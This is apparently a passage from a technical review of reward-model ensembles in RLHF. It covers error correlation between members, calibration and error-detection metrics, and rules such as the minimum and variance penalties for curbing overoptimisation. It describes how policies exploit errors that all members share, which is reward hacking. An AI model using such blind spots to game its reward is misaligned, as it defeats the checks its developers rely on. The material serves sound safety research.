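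With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the gap. In a further test with Qwen, another family of base models, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Every member of an ensemble built on Llama alone would inherit Llama's leaning, so disagreement among the members would not reveal it. The test covers only single words and a few kinds of value, and it does not measure how much reward models on the same base differ.

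Afrin and Shihab come closer to measuring how much diversity sharing removes. They scored answers from two small language models with reward models from three families and compared the scores with those of a separate Llama-based reward model. Pairs of reward models built on DeBERTa, an older language model, were equivalent to between 1.09 and 1.16 independent models, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Four reward models drawn from all three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which implies an average correlation a little above 0.5. They did not test pairs from different families, so they draw no conclusion about mixing families.

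Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. The nine language-model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast of it counts as an error. Both studies tested general language models, not scalar reward models, but their results suggest that changing the base model reduces shared error without eliminating it.

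### Checking an ensemble

The variance of the members' raw scores is a poor measure of their diversity. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a median variance above 3.81 across ten output heads on a shared network. The heads were trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which does not fix the constant offset in each head's scores, so this variance may not mean that they rank answers differently. The paper also measures the variance of the difference between two answers' rewards, which is a better measure because the offsets cancel.

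A developer can estimate how correlated the members' errors are on held-out pairs by subtracting the human label (1 or 0) from each member's predicted probability and correlating the results between members. But random variation in the labels makes this correlation far too high. Suppose people prefer one answer 70% of the time, and each member's prediction is off by about 0.05, independently of the others. The measured correlation is then about 0.99, although the true correlation between the members' errors is 0. Counting the pairs that two members both rank wrongly has the same problem, because a mistaken label makes both look wrong.

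Two independent labels for each pair solve this, in a version of a correction that Afrin and Shihab propose:

1. Randomly decide which answer in each pair to call A, and have each member predict the probability that people prefer A.
2. Subtract one label from member i's prediction and the other label from member j's.
3. Multiply the two differences and average over all the pairs. The noise in the labels cancels on average.
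4. Do the same using member i for both predictions, which estimates its error variance.
5. Divide the average from step 3 by the average of the error variances for i and j to estimate ρ.

Estimating the variance of the prediction errors takes a lot of labels. If a typical prediction is off by 0.1, the error variance is 0.01. Where people prefer one answer about 70% of the time, estimating that variance to within a standard error of 0.001 takes about 48,500 pairs with two labels each. With ten labels per pair, averaged in two groups of five, it takes about 2,800 pairs. A bias that all the annotators share will still go undetected.

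A gold reward model is cheaper, but its own errors appear in every member's measured error. If the true correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.3 and the gold model's independent errors are as large as a member's, the measured correlation will be 0.65. If the gold model makes the same mistakes as the members, the measured correlation can be too low. Using two gold models helps only if their errors are independent and both track quality. The two gold models that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

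Some measures designed for multiple-choice tests do not work for comparisons of two answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A comparison of two answers has only one wrong choice, so the result would always be 100%. The paper also finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so more accurate ensemble members may be less diverse.

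**Agreement on one member's choices.** This check takes the answers that one member scores highest and measures how much of their apparent gain also appears in the other members' scores. It needs no new labels. It uses 32 or 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, with each member's scores centred within each prompt and put on the same scale. An outside reward model, with a different base model but the same training labels, scores the stored answers once for comparison. If 95% of the gain appears in the other members' scores and 75% in the outside model's, the ensemble's disagreement exposes only a fifth of the overrating that the outside model exposes (5% against 25%). The outside model should be about as accurate as the members, because a noisier one would show less of any gain.

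*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) ran a similar check on eight reward models that all started from Llama-3-8B. It compared how they ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and which answer each model ranked first. The models were meant to represent people with different preferences, so low agreement was the aim. In an ensemble that estimates uncertainty, low agreement can also mean that some members are inaccurate, so a developer should check each one's accuracy too.

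Agreement on ordinary answers can be misleading, because a policy produces increasingly unusual answers as it trains. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining. A developer can take the same measurement in a short trial run and have people label some of the later answers. If labelled quality falls while the reward models still agree, the policy is exploiting an error they share.

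Tracking simple features of the answers during the trial run also helps, such as their length, the share that are lists, and how much text they copy from the prompt. Comparing these features with those of the preferred answers in the training data takes almost no computation, and Eisenstein and colleagues used this comparison to document the exploits that their ensembles had missed.

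## Testing whether disagreement predicts error

Disagreement among ensemble members is useful only if it is larger on the answers that the ensemble scores wrongly. Studies of reward models often report calibration instead, a different property that is easier to achieve.

### Calibration and error detection

Preference probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by probability and averages the mismatch:

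ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number of predictions, p_b is the average predicted probability in the bin, and f_b is the fraction of the bin's pairs in which people preferred the first answer. A bin that holds a tenth of the predictions, with p_b = 0.70 and f_b = 0.64, adds 0.006 to the sum. *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once in each order. If the preferred answer always came first, f_b would be 1 in every bin and even a perfect model would look badly calibrated.

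ECE depends only on the final probabilities, so an ensemble whose members never disagree can have an ECE of zero. Disagreement can also identify errors even when it is badly scaled. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten makes the intervals useless but doesn't change which answers are the most uncertain. The usual measure of error detection is the AUROC, here the probability that a random wrongly ranked pair has a higher uncertainty than a random correctly ranked one, and random uncertainties would give 0.5.

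Intervals around the scores can seem accurate overall but often miss the true reward for some kinds of answers. Suppose 80% of answers are familiar and 20% are unfamiliar, and the intervals contain the true reward for 99% of the familiar answers but only 54% of the unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is still 90%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call this overall figure marginal coverage and argue that a reward model needs conditional coverage, which has to hold for each answer. Among intervals that achieve it, they prefer narrower ones, because very wide intervals can contain the true reward without helping to distinguish between answers.

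### Confident and unconfident predictions

*RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval, m ± c·s, where m is the mean reward, s is its standard deviation and c is a multiplier, then compares the intervals of the two answers in a pair. For example, with c = 2, answer A with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an interval of 0.6 to 1.8. Answer B with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an interval of 0.0 to 0.8. The two intervals overlap between 0.6 and 0.8.

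The intervals allow a gap between 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 1.8 − 0.0 = 1.8. The probability that people prefer A therefore lies between σ(−0.2) = 0.45 and σ(1.8) = 0.86. The means alone give σ(0.8) = 0.69.

A prediction counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, and the confident-false rate is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. The prediction for the example pair is unconfident, whichever answer people prefer.

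The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) checks the probability bounds by binning predictions by their lower bound. It penalises a bin only if the average lower bound is higher than the fraction of pairs in which people preferred the first answer. If the average lower bound is 0.45 and that fraction is 0.60, the penalty is zero. If the fraction is 0.40, the penalty is 0.05, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Upper bounds need no separate measure, because a lower bound of 0.45 for A over B is also an upper bound of 0.55 for B over A.

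A low EBCE is weak evidence that the intervals are informative, because bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair give an EBCE of zero. Intervals with no width give an EBCE of half the ECE, so a model with an ECE of 0.02 and no uncertainty estimate has an EBCE of 0.01.

*RewardUQ* combines accuracy and confidence in a ranking score. With W for the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, CT for the confident-true rate and CF for the confident-false rate, the score is

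CT / [W + α(1 − W)] − CF / [(1 − W) + αW].

With α = 0, the score depends only on how often the model is confident when it is correct and when it is wrong, and with α = 1 it is CT − CF. The study uses α = 0.2 as a compromise, though any choice involves trade-offs.

At this setting, the ranking score still depends heavily on accuracy, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better uncertainty estimate. A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and is confident in half of its correct predictions but only a tenth of its wrong ones, scores 0.42. With zero-width intervals, the same model would be confident in every prediction and score 0.40. A model with 90% accuracy and zero-width intervals would score 0.62.

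### Intervals for differences

Separate intervals for A and B can greatly overstate the uncertainty about which is better. Three members could produce the means and standard deviations above by scoring A at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and B at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first member gives both answers their lowest scores and the third gives both their highest, but all three prefer A, by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The standard deviation of these gaps is only 0.1.

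In general, the standard deviation of the gap is

√(s_A² + s_B² − 2κ·s_A·s_B),

where κ is the correlation, across members, between their scores for A and their scores for B. With c = 2, the example gives:

| Members' scores for A and B | Standard deviation of the gap | Interval for the gap | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise and fall together (κ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.73 |
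| Are unrelated (κ = 0) | 0.36 | 0.08 to 1.52 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Move in opposite directions (κ = −1) | 0.50 | −0.20 to 1.80 | 0.45 to 0.86 |

The separate intervals always give the result in the bottom row, which is the widest possible. They are most misleading when a member adds the same offset to every answer to a prompt, because this pushes κ towards 1. The centring term described earlier pushes κ towards −1. If it worked perfectly, each member's two scores in a pair would sum to zero, so κ would be −1 and the separate intervals would be exactly right. In practice the term's weight is small or zero, and the Bayesian linear head has no such term, so the intervals are probably too wide by an amount that varies between methods.

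This is an old difficulty in the statistics of paired comparisons. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, note that statisticians usually impose a constraint to determine separate Bradley–Terry scores. If the constraint sets B's score to zero, that score has no uncertainty, and A's score has all the uncertainty of the gap between them. Another constraint would divide the uncertainty differently, but the uncertainty of the gap would stay the same.

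In *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of language models that simulate survey-style responses from users, disagreement between models identified invalid estimates of contrasts with an AUROC of 0.87, 0.16 higher than for absolute levels. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. That constant error would cancel when one country is compared with another. The study did not test reward models, but an error common to two answers to one prompt also cancels when a reward model compares them.

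A developer should therefore compute each member's gap first, then take the standard deviation of the gaps. The *RewardUQ* software returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each answer, which are not enough to recover the spread of the gaps. The developer has to keep the individual members' scores or, for the Bayesian head, the covariance matrix.

### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models so far. It tested four methods:

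| Method | Source of the spread | What training changes | Largest starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output heads | 20 multi-layer heads | The heads only | 32 billion |
| Adapters | 8 adapters, each with a linear head | Adapters and heads | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer | A policy trained with DPO | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula for one head | The head only | 32 billion |

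The dropout method uses the reward implied by a DPO policy. It applies dropout masks just before the layer that predicts the next word, so the ensemble members share everything below that layer, much as output heads do.

The study started with models from two families. Qwen3 models are general language models, and the study used sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

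The researchers chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback. They kept only settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on its validation pairs, then took those with the highest ranking score. They trained separately on three datasets: UltraFeedback with about 62,000 pairs, a Skywork dataset with 77,000, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model with 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. It covers four categories (ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), and the researchers averaged their measures over them.

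The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the output heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the network frozen gained the most from starting with a Skywork reward model, but they did worse than adapters and dropout on plain Qwen3 models.

Starting from a Skywork model helps partly because those models were trained on hundreds of times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. Output heads on a frozen Skywork model also inherit its mistakes.

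Larger starting models gave diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the confident-true rate rose faster with size than the confident-false rate fell. Small models were less certain on average, and many of their probabilities were close to one half.

The methods differed little in calibration. In the paper, ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE typically below 0.04, although the *RewardUQ* project page gives 0.04 as a limit for every configuration. With output heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, however, EBCE rose sharply and the ranking score also worsened. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause but does not test it. A developer who plans to put heads on a model of this size should recheck the bounds rather than rely on results from smaller models.

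The Bayesian head's lead also depends on the multipliers. *RewardUQ* used c = 2 for output heads and dropout but c = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The Bayesian head's standard deviation is also too small, because the study drops the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) from the formula. In the example with A and B, the pair becomes confident at any multiplier below 1.6. Changing c can therefore change the confident-true and confident-false rates without changing which answers have the highest uncertainty under a given method. Reporting an AUROC for each method would have removed this dependence.

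The study leaves two larger gaps. None of the four methods is a full-copy ensemble, so the results cannot show how much sharing a network worsens the uncertainty estimates. All the answers also come from fixed datasets, not from a policy trained against the reward model. The researchers left out reinforcement learning to keep its complications out of the comparison, but they could have avoided most of these by collecting answers from a single training run and scoring the same answers with all four methods.

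### A direct test of error detection

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) measured error detection directly, using five models fine-tuned separately from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each trained on about 10,000 comparisons, and no two models shared any prompts. The models estimate the probability that one answer beats another without giving each answer a separate reward, so offsets are not a problem. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the labels.

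On 37,614 new comparisons, the ensemble's accuracy fell steadily as disagreement rose, from 92.0% in the tenth of pairs with the least variance to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. The researchers compared three measures of uncertainty:

| Measure | AUROC | Error rate in the most uncertain tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the mean probability to one half | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Variance of the members' probabilities | 0.670 | 40.6% |
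| Jensen–Shannon divergence between members | 0.654 | 39.7% |

The error rate over all pairs was 24.3%, so each measure found more errors than chance would. But the best measure was closeness to one half, which doesn't measure disagreement. A single reward model can provide a version of it with no extra computation.

The variance may predict error partly because it depends on how close the mean probability is to one half. The standard deviation of the members' probabilities is roughly p(1 − p) times the standard deviation of their gaps, where p is the mean probability. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard deviation of the probabilities is about 0.10 at p = 0.5 but only 0.02 at p = 0.95. The variance is therefore high for near ties even if the members disagree about the gap no more than usual. Comparing pairs with similar mean probabilities would show whether disagreement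 helps predict error beyond what the mean probability already does.

Near ties also produce errors that no reward model can avoid. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that predicts exactly 60% will still contradict 40% of the individual labels. More training data will not remove those errors, so they don't reflect epistemic uncertainty. A better target for disagreement to predict is the distance between the predicted probability and the true one. Gleave and Irving tested this with their full copies and found that disagreement correlated only weakly with that distance.

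Another test is to use the uncertainty estimate to choose which pairs a stronger model should judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent uncertain pairs to a stronger but more expensive language model and let the reward model decide the rest. This was significantly more accurate on reward model benchmarks than sending the same number of random pairs. The test measures only how well the estimate finds errors that the stronger model can correct, so finding pairs on which both models would be guessing doesn't improve the result. A developer could run the test with each ensemble design and compare the gains in accuracy at equal cost.

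### Answers from a policy in training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that a reward model that predicts well on its training distribution can still be unreliable on the answers that an optimised policy produces. The same is true of uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues adjust their intervals on held-out data to guarantee marginal coverage, but the guarantee assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and a policy moves away from that distribution as it trains.

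Formenti and colleagues also tested their ensemble on answers from trained policies. One policy wrote an answer, and another read it and wrote an alternative. The second policy was trained to raise the ensemble's variance on the pair, and the first to lower it. Before training, 10% of the pairs exceeded a chosen variance threshold, and afterwards 33.7% did. The ensemble ranked 29.7% of these high-variance pairs wrongly, compared with 19.4% of all the pairs from the trained policies. Disagreement still predicted error, but about half of the wrongly ranked pairs fell below the threshold.

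The comparison between policies is less encouraging, because higher average disagreement did not come with more errors. Training nearly tripled the average variance, from 0.0051 to 0.0139, while the ensemble's error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. This may be because the untrained policies wrote similar answers, which are hard to rank but leave little room for disagreement. The policies were also trained to change the disagreement, whereas RLHF trains a policy to raise the reward.

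*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* describes an older experiment on that case, covering dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a policy with PPO against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and saved its answers every ten steps. They then compared several uncertainty estimates with the difference between the proxy reward and the reward from a 13-billion-parameter gold model.

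Their own estimate uses the last layer of one reward model. It resembles the Bayesian linear head but sums over single answers instead of differences between answers, so it measures how unfamiliar a representation is. It rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. An ensemble of three separate 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to roughly match the single model in total size, tracked that gap less closely, especially on summaries, and using five did not help.

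This result supports using one large network rather than several small ones at equal memory, but it does not show that sharing a network improves the estimate. The small models came from a different family, OpenLLaMA, and the researchers suspect that they had learned the preferences less well. The experiment also included three full 7-billion-parameter models, but the researchers claim an advantage only over ensembles of comparable total size. The comparison did not include output heads or adapters.

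It also matters when uncertainty rises. The researchers also tried a Gaussian process, another way to estimate uncertainty from the last layer. On summaries, its uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards were still close. Using that uncertainty as a penalty would have penalized the policy while it was still improving.

A more general problem with tracking uncertainty through a training run is that the gap between proxy and gold grows with time, and so does almost anything else that measures how far the policy has moved. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) demonstrates this for ensembles on frozen features that predict how a physical scene will change. When the researchers pooled predictions for different numbers of steps ahead, the number of steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. The same objection applies to the rise in disagreement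 that Zhai and colleagues recorded as KL divergence grew.

The remedy is to compare predictions made the same number of steps ahead. In the physical scenes, disagreement one step ahead had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error and picked out the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. At 11 to 15 steps ahead, the correlation was only about 0.2, even though disagreement had kept growing. The equivalent test for a reward model is to compare answers to the same prompt from one saved version of the policy, and check whether the members disagree most where the predicted difference in reward is most wrong. Repeating this for later versions would show whether disagreement still predicts error once the policy has begun to exploit the ensemble's errors.

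## Using the ensemble to limit overoptimisation

Training a policy requires one reward for each answer, so a developer has to combine the members' scores. The usual rules for combining them differ in how they treat answers on which the members disagree, but none can correct a mistake that all the members make.

### Four rules and three answers

Suppose three members score three answers to one prompt, and the developer has already removed any offsets between the members. Answer A is decent. Answer B gets a high score from two members but not from the third. Answer C is bad, but it has a feature that all three members have learned to reward.

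| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Lower confidence bound (c = 1) | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 5.0, 4.9, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The variance penalty in the last column is m − λs², where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation and λ is a constant. B scores higher than A on the mean but lower under the three cautious rules. C scores highest under every rule. A larger penalty would not help, because A and C have the same spread, so C stays 3 points ahead of A whatever the values of c and λ.

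Averaging the members' scores relies on their errors largely cancelling. If one of three members overrates an answer by 6 points, the mean rises by 2, so Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a cautious rule.

Taking the minimum of the members' scores works if at least one member does not overrate the answer. This method has no constant to set, but its estimate becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

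The lower confidence bound and the variance penalty both rest on the assumption that larger disagreement means larger error, but the variance penalty grows more steeply. B's standard deviation is 18 times A's, but its variance is 337 times A's, so a variance penalty barely lowers scores when disagreement is small and lowers them heavily when it is large. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean and standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking, whereas c can stay the same.

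Both penalties can rank one answer below another even when no member scores it lower. Suppose the members score one answer 2, 2 and 2, and another 2, 2 and 5. The lower confidence bound with c = 1 gives the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.3. This cannot happen with the mean or the minimum.

### Setting the penalty

In the example, A scores higher than B under the lower confidence bound once c exceeds 0.4, and under the variance penalty once λ exceeds 0.21. Coste and colleagues divide by k instead of k − 1 when they compute the variance, which raises the λ threshold to 0.31. At λ = 0.1, one of the values they used, B would still score higher.

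Hahami and colleagues derive most of these rules from a single formula:

r̃ = −β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k].

The derivation assumes an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with low scores, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. For answer B and β = 1, the adversary puts 92% of the weight on the member that scored it 0.6, and the combined reward is 1.6. A's reward stays at 2.0. The formula approaches the mean as β becomes very large, because the adversary can then barely change the weights, and it approaches the minimum as β approaches zero.

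If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to m − s²/(2β), which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues propose setting this β equal to the β in the policy's KL penalty, so that λ needs no separate tuning. They acknowledge that the β in the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, while the β in the formula sets how much to distrust the reward.

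This default can make the penalty very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in their main PPO runs, which would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n. Answer B would then get a reward of about −166, although no member scored it below 0.6. The exact formula gives 0.61. Hahami and colleagues point out the same problem in an example with ten members, but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. When β is small compared with the spread of the scores, the exact formula seems the better choice, since its result cannot fall below the lowest score. Limiting the variance penalty so that the reward cannot fall below that score would have a similar effect.

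The argument for lowering B's reward is that training pushes a policy towards overrated answers. Uncertainty alone does not justify lowering it. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula with the signs reversed, which raises the reward of an uncertain answer. With β = 1, B would get 3.4 instead of its mean of 2.7.

A developer can try several values of c or λ in short training runs and have people or an outside judge compare the resulting policies. A value that worked for full copies may be too small for members that share a network. If sharing halves the standard deviation, c has to double and λ has to quadruple to produce the same penalty.

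### Full copies as the reference point

Coste and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. Their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. They used the policy to generate two answers to each of 46,000 prompts and the gold model to label the better one.

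Human annotators often disagree, so the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five full copies, all trained on the same data. The copies differed in the random starting weights of the output head and in the order of the data. Their accuracy on held-out pairs was between 60% and 75%.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the 44-million-parameter ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimisation when answers were scored by the ensemble's minimum reward or with a variance penalty, but scoring by the mean reward led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

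Those percentages depend on where the gold model's scale happens to put zero, so win rates are a better guide. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the answers chosen by the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty beat those chosen by a single reward model 57.8%, 58.3% and 58.2% of the time. The choice of rule hardly mattered. It mattered more in PPO, as the win rates against single reward models for the other two sizes show (again with 25% label noise):

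| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The PPO figures have a standard deviation of three to four points across the different single models used as the opponent. The pattern makes sense, because best-of-n can only pick from answers that the original policy gives, while PPO can move towards answers that one faulty member overrates.

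In PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward, and in a longer run of 10,000 steps the gold reward stayed close to its best level. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered its gold reward considerably. The ensemble therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point before the gold reward falls.

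Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little. The cautious rules also kept their advantage with larger reward models and more training data. Reward models with lower loss on held-out pairs were not reliably safer. Among five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

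The printed examples show factual errors that the ensembles missed. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model keeps repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeats itself less, but places the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The one trained with the minimum puts it 43 miles away. Seattle–Tacoma airport is about 14 miles south of the city centre. A policy this small may not have learned the distance, but reward models that cannot check such details will not penalise it for including them, and disagreement between five copies of one model will not expose the error.

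### Output heads and a different kind of caution

Ahmed and colleagues found that the minimum of three output heads protected a policy about as well as full copies did. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan also trained policies against output heads in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, which changed considerably between its first version in 2024 and its current one from October 2026. Their separate 2025 paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, has the same basic idea.

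Their first ensemble has ten linear heads on Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. They trained the whole network with one head and stopped early. They then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained the heads. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB on disk, compared with about 90 GB for ten full copies. Training the heads took 7 hours on four graphics processors, and the initial training took 51 hours.

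The figure captions in the current version call these heads "independently trained reward models", which is misleading because all ten use the same frozen features. Offsets between the heads can also contribute to the large variance of their raw scores.

The random starting weights of the nine new heads may be another source of disagreement, and may account for much of it. The heads trained for 2,060 steps with the AdamW optimiser, at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and decayed. AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. Common initialisations for a layer of this width give weights of around 0.01 to 0.02.

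**Weighting the KL penalty.** The 2024 and 2025 papers leave the reward unchanged and strengthen the KL penalty for uncertain answers. In the 2025 version, the penalty for an answer is the variance of its reward across the heads times log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], so the policy can move freely towards answers on which the heads agree and only slightly towards others.

Both papers tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the 2024 version, GPT-2 continued the first few words of film reviews, and a larger reward model scored the results. Across 40 policies per method, the average score was 0.34 for ordinary PPO and 0.22 for the variance-aware method, compared with 0.19 for the starting policy. The variance-aware policies' scores had a lower variance (0.012 against 0.06), but their average gain was only 0.03, against 0.15 for ordinary PPO. If the policies' scores are roughly normal,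 about 39% of the variance-aware policies would be worse than the starting policy, compared with 27% for ordinary PPO.

The 2025 paper reports the opposite. With 80 policies per method, the variance-aware method averaged 0.34 and ordinary PPO averaged 0.31, which is not a significant difference. Of the variance-aware policies, 5% fell below the starting policy, compared with 29% for ordinary PPO. The results may differ from the 2024 version's partly because that version used each head in turn as the reward, while the 2025 paper describes using the heads' mean.

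Banerjee and colleagues also found lower risk with larger policies, but they did not test ensembles. Instead, a language model gave each answer a range of possible scores. The reward was drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint was treated as the true score. The width of the range was therefore an exact guide to the error, which is not true of the spread of scores in any real ensemble.

**Dividing by the variance.** The October 2026 version uses the reward

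(r − b) / s²,

where s² is the variance and b is an average reward that gives more weight to answers with low variance. The paper proves that a policy update based on the reward's covariance has the lowest possible chance of making the policy worse, provided that the reward errors are normal and average zero, and that the update is small enough. A mistake shared by all the heads breaks the assumption about averages. The paper also acknowledges that for whole texts the required update is too small for a computer to represent, so its PPO method is only an approximation.

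This objective keeps uncertain answers from having much influence in either direction, whereas the minimum and the usual penalties push them down. Calculated from the mean scores for A, B and C, b is about 3.5. A then gets −150, B gets −0.2 and C gets +150. In real training, a lower limit on the variance prevents such extreme numbers. B now ranks above A because A is certainly below average and B is only possibly so.

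For the language-model experiments, the researchers put 20 output heads on Llama-3.2-1B and trained the heads and the network together on about 9,700 human comparisons. Each PPO run used one head as the reward and the other heads to estimate the variance. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B policies that were no better than the starting policy according to a gold reward model:

| Heads | KL limit | Ordinary PPO | Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) | Reward divided by variance |
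|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 14.5 |

The gap is large, but the setting is unusual. The heads ranked only 58.6% of held-out pairs correctly, and their average loss was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It is not surprising that ordinary PPO often made the policy worse with such a weak reward model. The measure also doesn't reflect how much the successful policies improved.

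The effect of ensemble size is hard to judge from these numbers. Ordinary PPO does not use the variance, so the number of heads should not affect it, yet its failure rate rises from 64.3% to 74.0% when the number drops from 20 to 5. Something else must have differed between the runs, and it may also explain part of the rise from 4.7% to 14.5% for the new objective. A simulation in the same paper gives clearer evidence. The chance of ending up worse was 3.4% when the method ignored uncertainty and 0.8% when it used the exact variances. With variances estimated from five members, the chance was 2.3%, but with three members it was 5.2%, higher than when the method ignored uncertainty.

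All the language-model experiments in the 2026 version use heads on a shared network, so they cannot show whether full copies would have done better.

### Why studies disagree about the minimum and the mean

Coste et al. found that the minimum and the variance penalty both worked better than the mean in PPO. Zhai et al., who used adapters, similarly found that a policy overoptimised the mean unless an uncertainty penalty was added. Zhang et al. found no significant difference between the mean and the lower confidence bound. Eisenstein et al. compared several rules. According to later papers, they found that simple averaging often did about as well as more complicated rules, and that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were highly correlated.

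A penalty changes the ranking only if the spread differs between answers. If every answer had a standard deviation of 0.5, a lower confidence bound with c = 1 would subtract 0.5 from every mean score and leave the ranking unchanged. The 2026 version of the Banerjee paper found that the variances of real answers to the same prompt differed little. That may be why its variance penalty had almost no effect, although λ was also small and the penalty was applied to one head's score instead of the mean.

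When the spread of the members' scores is uninformative, their minimum can do worse than their mean because it discards information. If three members have independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ², the error variance is 0.33σ² for their mean and 0.56σ² for their minimum, so taking the minimum only adds noise.

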